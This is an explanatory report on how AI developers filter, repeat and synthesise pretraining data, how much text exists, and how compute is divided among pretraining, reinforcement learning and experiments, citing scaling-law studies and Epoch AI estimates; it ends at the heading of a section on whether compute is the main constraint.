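Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Much of it is of little use for training, so developers usually filter it in two stages. Simple rules remove pages that have repetitive text or contain few common words, and then a small classifier scores the remaining pages so developers can keep the best. DCLM-Baseline, an open dataset, contains 3.8 trillion tokens filtered from a pool of 240 trillion.

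Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that how strictly to filter data depends on how long the model will train. They worked with CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and a pool of 128 million captioned pictures. One popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose picture and caption match best. For models that trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, this filter raised average accuracy on 18 tests by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. At that point, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on the full pool.

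To find the best filter for other budgets, they sorted the pairs by quality into groups of about 13 million and trained models on each group separately, for up to ten passes. They described the error after n examples as

error = a × n^b + d

where a, b and d are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls. It was −0.18 for the top tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth tenth. Goyal and colleagues assumed that b shrinks by a constant factor with each repeat. In the fitted curves, the top tenth became less useful after four passes than the fourth tenth was on its first. They calculated that the best share to keep was 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, 20% for up to 350 million and 30% beyond that. Real training runs showed the same pattern.

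These numbers do not carry over to text, because a CLIP model compares each picture with many captions and can use the same examples for far more passes. For language models, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports a similar trend even when no text repeats. The best share to keep rose from 3% of the pool below 1e21 FLOP to 10% at about 1e22 and 30% beyond 1e23, or roughly

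best share (in %) = 4e-5 × C^0.25

A possible reason is that large models can learn from noisy text that only makes small ones worse. But the runs behind this formula used at most 6e21 FLOP, so the 30% figure is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes similar experiments with a different filter and finds no clear trend after allowing for noise. Looser filters are therefore easier to justify when a developer would otherwise have to repeat its best text many times.

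In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how filtering affects models when compute is almost unlimited. They took a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it, and trained models of many sizes for many passes. Models with 15 million parameters continued to do worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five. Large models even improved when trained on extra pages with their words shuffled, perhaps because such pages still show which words occur together.

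Developers still have reason to filter their data. For a model with a billion parameters, training on unfiltered text became better than training on the output of one standard filter after about one pass over a 670-million-token pool, but only after ten passes over a 10-billion-token pool. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 1e30 FLOP, about a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Their largest pool was 24,000 times smaller than the full one, so the figure is very rough. Even if it is ten times too high, filtering will still benefit the largest training runs of the next few years.

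### Choosing data with small proxy runs

Teams choose datasets much as they choose model sizes, by experimenting on small models. They prepare several versions of the data, for example with different filters or different shares of code, and train the same small model, called a proxy, on each. They compare the results on a set of benchmarks and use the best-performing version of the data for the large run. Some teams train proxies of several sizes and extrapolate a scaling law for each dataset.

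In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Some datasets mixed two sources in different proportions, and others left out code or Reddit posts from a single source. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters.

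Proxy models with 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets for a larger model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and each used about 2% of the larger model's compute. Many of the mistakes probably involved datasets of nearly equal quality, since even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across repeat runs was up to two percentage points. None of the eight methods of extrapolating a scaling law gave better decisions for the same compute. This is surprising because only extrapolation can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow.

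The reliability of the rankings depended heavily on the test. The easier science questions in ARC gave reliable rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the full compute, while rankings from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guesses until the models were close to full size. Small models fail most hard questions whatever they train on, so their scores barely differ. Magnusson and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, even when it chose a wrong one. This raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to 80% on two programming tests, but it did not help with mathematics.

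Choosing data to match particular benchmarks can also lower a model's scores on others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that training on pages resembling ten benchmarks took about a fifth of the compute that unfiltered text needed to reach the same scores on those benchmarks. On 39 other benchmarks, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for a model trained with an ordinary quality filter.

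The 80% figure may be too optimistic for a frontier run. The largest models in *DataDecide* took about 7e20 FLOP, over a million times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) adds that small changes in a proxy's learning rate can change which dataset performs best. Each dataset has its own best settings, and the team training the large model will tune them. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) reports that developers successfully predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies with a thousandth of the compute, but notes that proxies alone cannot show whether proxies are reliable. A careful team will therefore retest its two or three best datasets at an intermediate size.

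Proxy runs also have to repeat data as many times as the large run will. If a developer plans four passes over 15 trillion tokens, a proxy that trains on 1 billion tokens should make four passes over 250 million. If the proxy instead draws 1 billion fresh tokens from the full dataset, the strictest filter will look better than it will be in the large run, where the best text runs out.

### What a repeated token is worth

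For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much developers lose by repeating text. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and made up to 1,500 passes over their data. In the largest comparison, one 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens, and another made four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. In a separate test with smaller models, up to four passes made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

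They summarised the results in a formula for D′, the number of fresh tokens that would have the same effect as the repeated ones:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. According to this formula, each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before, and no number of passes can make a dataset worth more than 16 times its size. For a dataset of 1 trillion tokens, it gives:

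| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of the last pass, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 8% |

Four passes over 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's dataset, would be worth about as much as one pass over 56 trillion fresh tokens. The 20-to-1 rule recommends about that many tokens for GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute.

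Developers can extend a dataset further by adding program code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the text with Python code without lowering scores on language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes over the combined data, which gives eight times as many training tokens with little loss of quality.

The formula has an important flaw, which is that repeated text can never do harm in it. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. This is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that their formula underestimated the loss of such models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, corrected it by counting repeated tokens as fresh and adding a separate penalty. The simplest version is

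L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where P is one more fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, because large models memorise faster.

The two formulas lead to different designs. To compare them, Lovelace and colleagues trained a model using the design from each formula for 500 million unique tokens. For their own formula, they used a version with more constants. They also trained a model using the design from DeepMind's original formula, which treats every token as new. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

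| Formula | Design for 1e19 FLOP | Perplexity | Design for 2e19 FLOP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's | 390 million parameters, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute produced a worse model with either of the older formulas. The new formula avoided this by using the extra compute for more parameters and making fewer passes over the text. It also fits the earlier team's data better, so it seems more reliable when text is very scarce.

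Four passes still look fairly safe for a very large run. A model of 2.8 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion unique tokens has about 0.2 parameters per unique token, compared with 0.8 to 4.4 in these tests, so the penalty should be smaller. This assumes the formula holds far beyond the 1 billion parameters that Lovelace and colleagues mostly used to fit it.

Some pages can be repeated more than others. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) finds that pages with many copies on the web tend to be better than average, and proposes choosing how many times to repeat each page based on its quality. Extreme repetition is risky, though. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times clearly made the model worse. Fine-tuning seems to tolerate more repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised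 Fine-Tuning* (2026), many passes over a small set of long worked solutions could beat one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

### How much text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated in 2024) estimates the supply of public text written by people. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from simulating the uncertainty in each number.

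| Source | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images | equivalent to 300 trillion | not given |
| Video | equivalent to 1,350 trillion | not given |

Villalobos and colleagues expected 10% to 40% of web text to be good enough to train on once developers had removed duplicates. They also expected developers to get three to five times as much value from that text by training on it repeatedly rather than once. That makes the indexed web equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. They projected that a single training run of about 5e28 FLOP would use this much between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as under the 20-to-1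 rule, they would reach that point about a year earlier.

The forecast started from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and growth of 2.4-fold a year, which gives roughly 58 trillion for 2026. Published dataset sizes are smaller. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion in 2026. The companies with the largest runs do not publish their token counts, so the biggest dataset of 2026 could well be larger than these. If OpenAI followed the 20-to-1 rule for GPT-6 Astra, it trained the model on about 56 trillion tokens, close to the forecast.

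The date of 2028 nevertheless looks a little early. If the compute of the largest runs triples every year from Astra's level, it will reach 5e28 FLOP in the spring of 2030, or in early 2029 if it grows fivefold a year. Developers who train on more tokens per parameter would still run out of data sooner.

New writing will not close the gap. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of web text to grow by at most 10% a year, while under the 20-to-1 rule the number of training tokens must grow with the square root of compute. Paying people to write more would hardly help either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, but training on them would violate users' privacy, and no single company has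 access to them all. Using all of them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

### Getting more from a small dataset

A developer with plenty of compute but little text can look for the best model a fixed dataset allows, however much compute that takes. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using 200 million tokens of web text. They first tried making more passes over the data and adding more parameters. Both eventually led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

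They then made three changes:

1. They used much stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so discourages memorising. The best setting for large models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.
2. They trained several models on the same text, with different random starting points, and averaged their predictions. This is called an ensemble. By their estimate, adding ever more and ever larger models would bring the loss down to 3.17.
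3. They had an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each write new text, and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text mixed with the original. This form of distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage in a model that takes an eighth as much compute to run.

The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the ordinary method using 3.75 times as much data. Similar gains appeared on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest size tested.

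The full method takes far more compute than standard training. The 20-to-1 rule pairs 200 million tokens with a 10-million-parameter model, and one pass over them takes 1.2e16 FLOP. If each of the five large models made 16 passes, as the tuning rule of Kim and colleagues implies, the ensemble took about 1.3e20 FLOP, or 11,000 times as much. Increasing the dataset to 15 trillion tokens and enlarging the models in proportion would require about 8e29 FLOP, hundreds of times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. For the largest general datasets, developers can therefore use the stronger regularisation but not the full method.

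Small specialised datasets are a better fit. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings. Part of the gain came from smaller batches, which the 73-billion-token run did not use, so the comparison overstates the saving in data.

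Work from 2026 supports the emphasis on regularisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that setting weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that a new regularisation method improves data efficiency, and fits a scaling law for training on repeated text.

Another approach is to change what the model learns to predict. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token, so every pass over a text trains it on the same prediction tasks. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, and each pass hides different ones, so the same text provides new tasks. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models outperform ordinary ones on repeated text once the compute budget is large enough. *Diffusion Language Models are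 Super Data Learners* (2025) also concludes that diffusion models learn more from each unique token.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the advantage to the random hiding of tokens, which acts as regularisation, so diffusion itself may matter little. Ordinary models did as well or better with strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A developer short of text can probably get most of the benefit without switching to a diffusion model.

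### Synthetic data

Models can write far more text than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Whether such text is useful for training depends on how developers generate it and what other data they mix it with.

The largest controlled test of synthetic training data is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 models. Training only on web pages that another model had rephrased was no faster than training on the original pages. But with a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with natural text alone at larger data budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Using rephrasing models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably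 produce better training text.

Rephrasing takes little compute compared with a frontier training run. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 5 trillion tokens and writes another 5 trillion uses about 1.6e23 FLOP, roughly a six-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Some developers already use rephrased data. Nemotron-CC, an open dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion (about 30%) that a model rephrased.

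The best-known risk is model collapse, in which text becomes steadily more uniform as each generation of models trains on the output of the last. This happens because a model's output contains fewer rare facts and unusual phrasings than the text it learned from. In the 2025 experiments, which covered only one generation, rephrased text showed no such damage, perhaps because every page still started from something a person wrote. Mixtures that included textbooks written entirely by a model did show the pattern that theories of collapse predict.

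Mixing real text with generated text seems to be the main safeguard. Kim and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a 300-million-parameter model on the original text plus text written by the first model, and the copy performed better than the first. In mathematics and programming, software can also check generated proofs and programs and discard the wrong ones. Most ordinary writing has no such check, so errors in generated text can pass into the next model.

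### When data becomes the limit

A short calculation shows when a developer will run out of text before it runs out of compute. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² FLOP. If the developer is willing to make four passes over U unique tokens, then D = 4U, and the budget that uses up the text is

C = 4.8 × U²

| Text | Unique tokens | Budget that uses it up (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
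| Filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian | about 100 million | 5e16 |
| The mathematics dataset in the test by Kim and colleagues | 73 billion | 2.6e22 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 6.9e25 |
| A dataset the size of Llama 3's | 15 trillion | 1.1e27 |
| Usable part of the indexed web | 50 to 200 trillion | 1.2e28 to 1.9e29 |

By this measure, a run of GPT-6 Astra's size needs more data than DCLM-Baseline contains and would use nearly all of a dataset like Llama 3's. It would have to be at least ten times larger to exhaust the usable web. A developer that can collect tens of trillions of good tokens is therefore still limited mainly by compute in general pretraining.

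Small models with long training runs reach the limit at a smaller budget. At 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, each budget in the table falls to a tenth. Strict filtering has a proportionally larger effect, because keeping half as much text cuts the budget to a quarter.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) goes further and calls data the true limiting factor, arguing that developers can always add chips or train for longer. That is reasonable for the kinds of data it lists as scarce, such as medicine, mathematics, good code and languages other than English. A university could train on all the filtered web text in Basque with a single graphics card. But for the largest general models, chips, power and money are limited too.

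Most large runs have plenty of general web text but too little text in certain subjects. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) offers a scaling law for this case, in which one source is effectively unlimited and the others are scarce. A developer can use it to set the number of passes separately for each source, instead of repeating the whole dataset because one part is small. The paper also cites evidence that good text in a widely used language can partly replace missing text in a rarer one.

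## How is compute shared among pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments?

A developer has a limited number of chips, so chip time used to train a flagship model can't be used for research, other models or answering users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, and that only about 7% of that went to the final training runs of the models it released.

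### How large the fleets are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
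| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratories, cloud customers and older products such as recommendation systems.

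A single training run can occupy much of a company's chip fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents that year. If OpenAI had 200,000 by mid-year, training GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and a half of them.

GPT-6 Astra was a bigger run on a much bigger fleet. It used at least 100,000 Blackwell chips, with computing power equal to at least a seventh of the fleet's at the end of 2025. The run took an estimated 9.4e26 FLOP, about 4% of what that fleet could do in a year at 40% utilisation.

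### Final runs and the rest of research

OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It also reportedly recorded $1 billion for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion. It could not tell how OpenAI separated research from training, so it added the two together and then estimated the cost of each released model's final training run.

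| Use of compute, OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the first row. Multiplying the midpoints of the ranges for its number of chips, days of training and price per chip-hour gives a cost of about $390 million. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Even if the final runs cost twice the estimate, they would make up only a fifth of research and development spending.

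Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

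Spending nine dollars on exploration for every dollar on final training can be worth it because developers carry most of what they learn into later models. If only one model benefited, the exploration would have to make the final run about ten times as efficient to be worth more than a run ten times as large, though some discoveries do improve efficiency that much.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can read their papers, study their models or train on their output. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share does not fit the pattern, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

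Inference has since taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute. In 2025, the company split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Inference and research are also getting harder to separate, because researchers now use models to do research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month.

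### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The final training of GPT-5 very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which would make GPT-5 the first GPT to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a way to improve a model with less compute.

Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which covers all the later stages of training. Developers then began training reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that needed $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training would now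 need $20 million for pretraining and the same $2 million for post-training.

The next improvement was also cheap. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For the smaller model in the illustration, tripling post-training compute would cost an extra $4 million, compared with an extra $40 million for pretraining.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time, the chips for experiments and the problems to train on. A larger model uses more compute for each attempt at a problem, so experiments on it are slower and more expensive. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. It also had too few GPUs for the hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 that the older pattern implied. Transformer quotes an Epoch AI researcher's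 estimate that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

OpenAI has not confirmed any of this, and it may simply have wanted a model that was cheaper to run for its hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI gives this reason less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one. If OpenAI did use GPT-4.5 to write training data for GPT-5, the comparison of their training compute also depends on which model's total includes the compute used to write that data.

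Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5 because it argued that RL could not keep using so little compute for long. By one estimate, RL compute was growing tenfold every four months. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9%, the second raises it by 82%, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the whole training budget. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good text or of RL problems might still limit training compute.

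Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more training compute than GPT-4.5, but this is a weak test of the argument. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in 2025, so Astra could exceed GPT-4.5 with a smaller share of the chips. The total also doesn't show how much of the increase was RL. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does establish that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so OpenAI did not simply add more RL to an old one.

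### How reinforcement learning uses compute

RL repeats three steps:

1. Some of the chips, called generators, run the model on a batch of problems and write several attempts at each.
2. Software checks the answers, or another model grades them, and each attempt gets a score.
3. The other chips, called trainers, adjust the parameters so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. They then send the new parameters to the generators.

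Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. The average score is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics in batches of 48 problems, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens, so a full batch could reach 11 million tokens. At eight operations per parameter per token for generation and update together, that is up to 7e17 FLOP. One update of a fairly small model could therefore take more compute than training AlexNet did. The update brings in only 768 scores as outside information, whereas pretraining gives the model a correct answer for every token.

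Grading can add to the compute used. If a second model of the same size reads every attempt, it adds two operations per parameter per token, or a quarter more. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was the first of its models for which other models had played a significant part in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Utilisation is also lower in RL than in pretraining, because much of the work is generating text. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining. For RL they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about RL utilisation. An hour of RL therefore adds far fewer operations to a model's training compute than an hour of pretraining on the same chip.

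Engineers can recover some of the lost time. In one common arrangement, the trainers wait for a whole batch of attempts, and the generators then wait for new parameters. Khatri and colleagues instead had the generators write continuously and switch to new parameters as soon as they arrived, even in the middle of an attempt. The trainers could get up to eight updates ahead. The model ended up about as good as with the common arrangement but needed less compute.

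The model learns nothing from its 16 attempts at a problem if they all get the same score, because none is better than the average. A model with a 95% chance of solving a problem has a 44% chance of getting all 16 attempts right, and at 99% that chance rises to 85%. Khatri and colleagues therefore permanently dropped a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

### Predicting the result of an RL run

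Pretraining loss falls along a smooth power law. In RL, developers usually track the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, which can't rise above 100%. Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fitted it more reliably than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's final recipe, a model reaches 80% of its eventual gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

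The formula is useful because the best method at a small budget is often not the best at a large one. Small batches and short attempts looked better early on but levelled off at a lower pass rate, so a team that picked the leader after a few thousand chip-hours would choose wrongly. Fitting the curve gives an early estimate of the pass rate at which a method will level off, although the first 1,500 hours or so were too erratic to include.

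The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted performance at 45,000.

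Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so a smaller difference between two recipes means little. Some differences were much larger. The estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team calculated the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers. The generators and trainers run different software, and tiny differences in the probabilities they calculated for each token had been distorting the updates.

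These predictions are good, but they only extend a run already under way by a factor of two or three, whereas pretraining laws predict the performance of large models from that of much smaller ones. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The curve has to be fitted again for each model. Scout overtook the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute, which a curve fitted to the smaller model could not have predicted. The largest run was equivalent to about 250,000 H100-hours, a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for all of Grok 4's training.

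### How much of training is now RL

DeepSeek gave one of the few exact figures for reinforcement learning (RL) compute. It used about 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI could only assume that RL took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the base model.

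xAI went much further with Grok 4 in July 2025. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the company said it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3. A slide at the launch seemed to put RL level with pretraining, without making clear whether it meant chip time or operations. If it meant chip time, and utilisation was 40% in pretraining and 10% in RL, then RL was half of the hours but only a fifth of the operations.

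That would also cast doubt on the estimate of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. Its figure of 5.0e26 FLOP would require 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is high even for pretraining. With half the hours at 40% and half at 10%, the total would be only 2.2e26 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI warns that both of its figures rest largely on vague statements from xAI. Uncertainty about utilisation will also affect any other hardware-based estimate for a model with a long RL stage.

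The clearest claim from 2026 concerns Cursor, a smaller company that makes a programming tool. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on the blog of the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that RL now uses more compute than pretraining at the leading laboratories. One specialised coding model is weak evidence for that, since RL compute can exceed pretraining compute much more easily when the base model is small. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to large bets on pretraining, RL and alignment, but has not said how it divided the compute among them.

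### From small runs to a large one

A frontier run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a bad setting may not show until weeks after the start. Engineers therefore work up to it through what some of them call derisking runs:

1. They train many small models, changing one thing at a time, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the design of a layer.
2. They fit a curve to the results and use it to judge which choices will still be better at full size.
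3. They transfer the winning settings to larger models. Some carry over unchanged. Others, such as the learning rate and batch size, have to change with size, so the small runs need to cover several sizes to show the pattern.
4. They test the full combination at an intermediate scale, then commit the chips.

Teams also use proxy runs to choose data. Leading developers rarely publish the details, but Khatri and colleagues documented each stage of the process for RL.

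| Stage | GB200-hours per run | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| First comparisons | 3,500 to 4,000 | One design choice at a time, against a standard recipe |
| Combined recipe | 16,000 | The best choices together, then with one of them reversed in each run |
| Large runs | 50,000 and 100,000 | The final recipe on Scout and on the 8-billion-parameter model |

The first stage was short partly because some options became unstable in longer runs. In the second stage, the team fitted each curve to the first 8,000 hours and checked it against the next 8,000. The largest run took less than a quarter of the study's compute, so even this modest project used most of its chip time to work out what to do.

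The 32-bit last layer helped a great deal in the first stage, but removing it in the second stage, with the rest of the recipe in place, made little difference. A team short of time might have dropped it, but Khatri and colleagues tested it again on Scout, where it clearly helped, and kept it. They also kept other choices that seemed redundant, reasoning that a setting with no visible benefit in one model can prevent a failure in another.

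Not every setting carried over to the last stage. The 100,000-hour run used a larger batch of 2,048 problems, which made training more stable. It also avoided a problem that had appeared with small batches, where scores on outside tests stopped improving while the pass rate on familiar problems kept rising.

A fitted curve remains useful after the large run has begun. Results below the curve probably mean that something has gone wrong, but if they follow it, the developer can calculate what more training would add. With B = 2, a model at four times C_mid has made 94% of the total gain the curve predicts, and doubling the compute would bring that to 98.5%. A developer with other work waiting might reasonably stop at four times C_mid and use the chips for the next experiment.

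## Is compute the main constraint on AI developers?

Compute clearly limits what a single training run can achieve, and it largely determines who can train a leading model. It is less certain that compute sets the pace of research inside the leading laboratories. The case for compute as the main constraint is weaker still for AI researchers in general, or at least it was in 2022, when a survey of more than 500 of them found more concern about skilled people and data than about compute. People who call compute the main constraint often do not specify which of these claims they mean, and then use evidence for one as if it supported the others.

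### The case for compute

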